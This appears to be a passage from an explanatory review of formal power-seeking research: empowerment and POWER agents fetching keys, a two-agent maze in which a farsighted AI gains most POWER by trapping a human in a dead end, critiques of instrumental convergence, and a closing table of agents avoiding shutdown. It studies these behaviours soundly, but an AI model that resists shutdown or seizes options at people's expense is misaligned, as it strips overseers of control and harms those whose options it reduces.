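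### Fetching a key

Ji and colleagues ran a simulation in which an empowerment maximiser acquires a resource. The environment is a 5 × 5 grid with walls and a hallway. The agent starts at the bottom of the hallway, and a key lies at the top. The agent needs the key to enter certain regions. It can move in four directions, stay put, pick up the key, or put the key back where it found it.

Ji and colleagues trained the agent with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, using its own empowerment as the reward at every step. Their version of empowerment concerns the state at a random stopping time, and they set γ to 0.99. To estimate it, they searched for policies that lead to very different futures and calculated how much information the choice among those policies could convey.

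The trained agent walked to the key, picked it up and went to the centre of the grid. It received no reward for holding the key or for reaching any particular square. In this respect it resembles the agent that bridged the lava stream, but here the agent has to carry the useful object.

They did not run a POWER maximiser for comparison, but the rules suggest that it would barely distinguish between having the key now and fetching it later when γ is close to 1. The agent can put the key back, so it can get from any state to any other, and every state approaches the same POWER as γ approaches 1. At lower γ, the key is useful because it saves time. An n-step count would also be the same with or without the key if n were large enough to include the trip to fetch it. If the key had been available only once, both measures would have favoured taking it at any long horizon.

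A random-goal agent would usually take the key too, provided its rewards depend on the whole state, including whether it holds the key. It can be in the unrestricted squares with or without the key but in the restricted regions only with it, so it holds the key in most states. It would then go to its favourite state and stay there, stopping at the centre only if that was its favourite.

In a separate test, Ji and colleagues used an 8 × 8 grid with walls and found high empowerment in the narrow openings between regions. With γ at 0.5, the centres of the regions on either side also have high empowerment, but with γ at 0.95 the highest values are at the opening. An agent with a longer horizon therefore prefers a place from which it can quickly reach either side.

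### Two agents in a maze

So far, no agent's power has reduced another's. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) extended POWER to two agents, a "human" and an "AI", in a 31-cell maze in *Instrumental convergence*. The human first learned an optimal policy for each of many random reward functions in a fixed environment. The AI then learned the best response to each of these policies, which stayed fixed. The researchers drew the two agents' goals independently and calculated each agent's POWER for all 961 combinations of positions.

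Although the agents' goals were unrelated, positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less, with a correlation of −0.54 at γ = 0.1. In one comparison with the human in the same cell, the human's POWER was 0.680 when the AI was in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI was at a junction, where it had more moves available. The AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human was.

Part of this conflict comes from how the experiment assigns rewards. Each reward belongs to a pair of positions, so when the AI moves, the human faces a new set of rewards. The agents could pass through each other in this version, so if the human's reward had depended only on the human's own cell, the AI's position would not have affected the human's POWER or the number of cells the human could reach.

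Harris and simonsdsuo then prohibited the agents from occupying the same cell, which let one block the other's way.

| Discount rate γ | Correlation when agents can share a cell | Correlation when they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking made the conflict milder for short-sighted agents but worse for farsighted ones. When the agents are short-sighted, the human and the AI both lose immediate options by standing next to each other, so both benefit from staying apart. When they are farsighted, the AI's POWER was highest where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the human's POWER was especially low there. This effect appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above about 0.9.

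The experiment shows that agents with independent goals can compete over options, at least in one small maze where the AI always adapts last. It does not show that POWER-seeking generally harms others, and Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why it does. An agent's effect on other people also depends on whose options it is trying to increase. Turner and colleagues cite earlier work on empowerment in games, in which an agent that minimised a human player's empowerment acted as an adversary and one that maximised it was helpful.

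### From usefulness to behaviour

Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that certain aims would help with a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad challenges the use of this idea in arguments about AI. In his reconstruction of these arguments, AI systems will seek power because power is valuable for many goals, and alignment is difficult because useful goals for which power is not valuable are hard to find.

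The calculations above show that an agent may not pursue something even when it is useful. Going from 64 reachable states to 128 helps half of all random goals and harms none, so it qualifies as a convergent aim. Yet a POWER maximiser with uniform rewards would not give up 0.01 of reward for it. Bostrom's condition requires only that an aim improve an agent's prospects, however slightly. An agent is more likely to pursue power when it can do so without giving up reward, when it has few options to begin with or when its rewards are drawn from a distribution with a long upper tail.

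Tarsney's result that power does not rank all of an agent's options raises a different difficulty. For example, empowerment and POWER disagree about the hub with three side rooms, so its ranking is uncertain. Shutdown is easier to rank. If an agent at a fork can choose between one terminal state and many others, both measures favour the larger set, and so do most goals if the observer treats all states symmetrically. The difficulty is more serious when the choice is between two large and dissimilar sets, such as a company's money and its reputation.

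The prediction can fail if what the states record makes them symmetric. If each state includes a log of all the agent's past actions, and the agent always has the same number of actions, empowerment is the same everywhere. If each history also has an independent reward, no state has more POWER than another with the same number of steps to go. Shutdown is an exception only if it stops the agent from adding to the log. A switched-off robot normally cannot act, so there is reason to expect the prediction about shutdown to hold even where predictions about keys or rooms fail.

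Another objection is that real AI systems do not follow optimal policies. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that in most real tasks the agent cannot observe the full state. They say their results do not prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. The thesis responds to the objection by extending the theory to *retargetable* decision-making procedures, which can pursue different outcomes when their parameters are changed. It argues that useful ways of training AI are often retargetable, and that the share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake.

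This reply makes the tendency less dependent on perfect optimisation, but it still counts parameter settings, which designers do not choose at random. A count also does not show how hard an agent would resist correction. Turner and colleagues suggest, in response to the point about designers, that it may be difficult to find a version of the reward that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Whether it is difficult depends on the training method and the task, which neither measure describes.

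### The behaviours side by side

The table uses uniform i.i.d. rewards, a farsighted random-goal agent and, where empowerment needs a price, a value of 1/6 per bit.

| Situation | Empowerment maximiser | POWER maximiser | Random-goal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown or 64 other terminal states | Avoids shutdown, gains 6 bits | Avoids shutdown, gains 0.485 | Avoids shutdown for 98.5% of goals |
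| The same choice, with a running cost of 0.5 for staying on | Avoids shutdown if it counts only states | Accepts shutdown | Avoids shutdown for 48% of goals |
| Doubling its states at 0.01 each time | Never stops | Stops at 64 states | At 64 states, buys another doubling for 26% of goals |
| Permanent loss of 32 states out of 64 | Loses 1 bit | Loses 0.015 | Loses its favourite for half of goals, at an average loss of 0.03 |
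| Permanent loss of 1 state out of 2 | Loses 1 bit | Loses 0.167 | Loses its favourite for half of goals, at an average loss of 0.33 |
| Three long-run options by a detour, or two directly | Takes the detour if it counts long-run options | Takes the detour | Takes the detour for 1/3 of goals |
| A key that opens more of the grid | Fetches it and waits in the centre | Gains little if it can fetch the key later | Usually fetches it, then goes to its favourite state |
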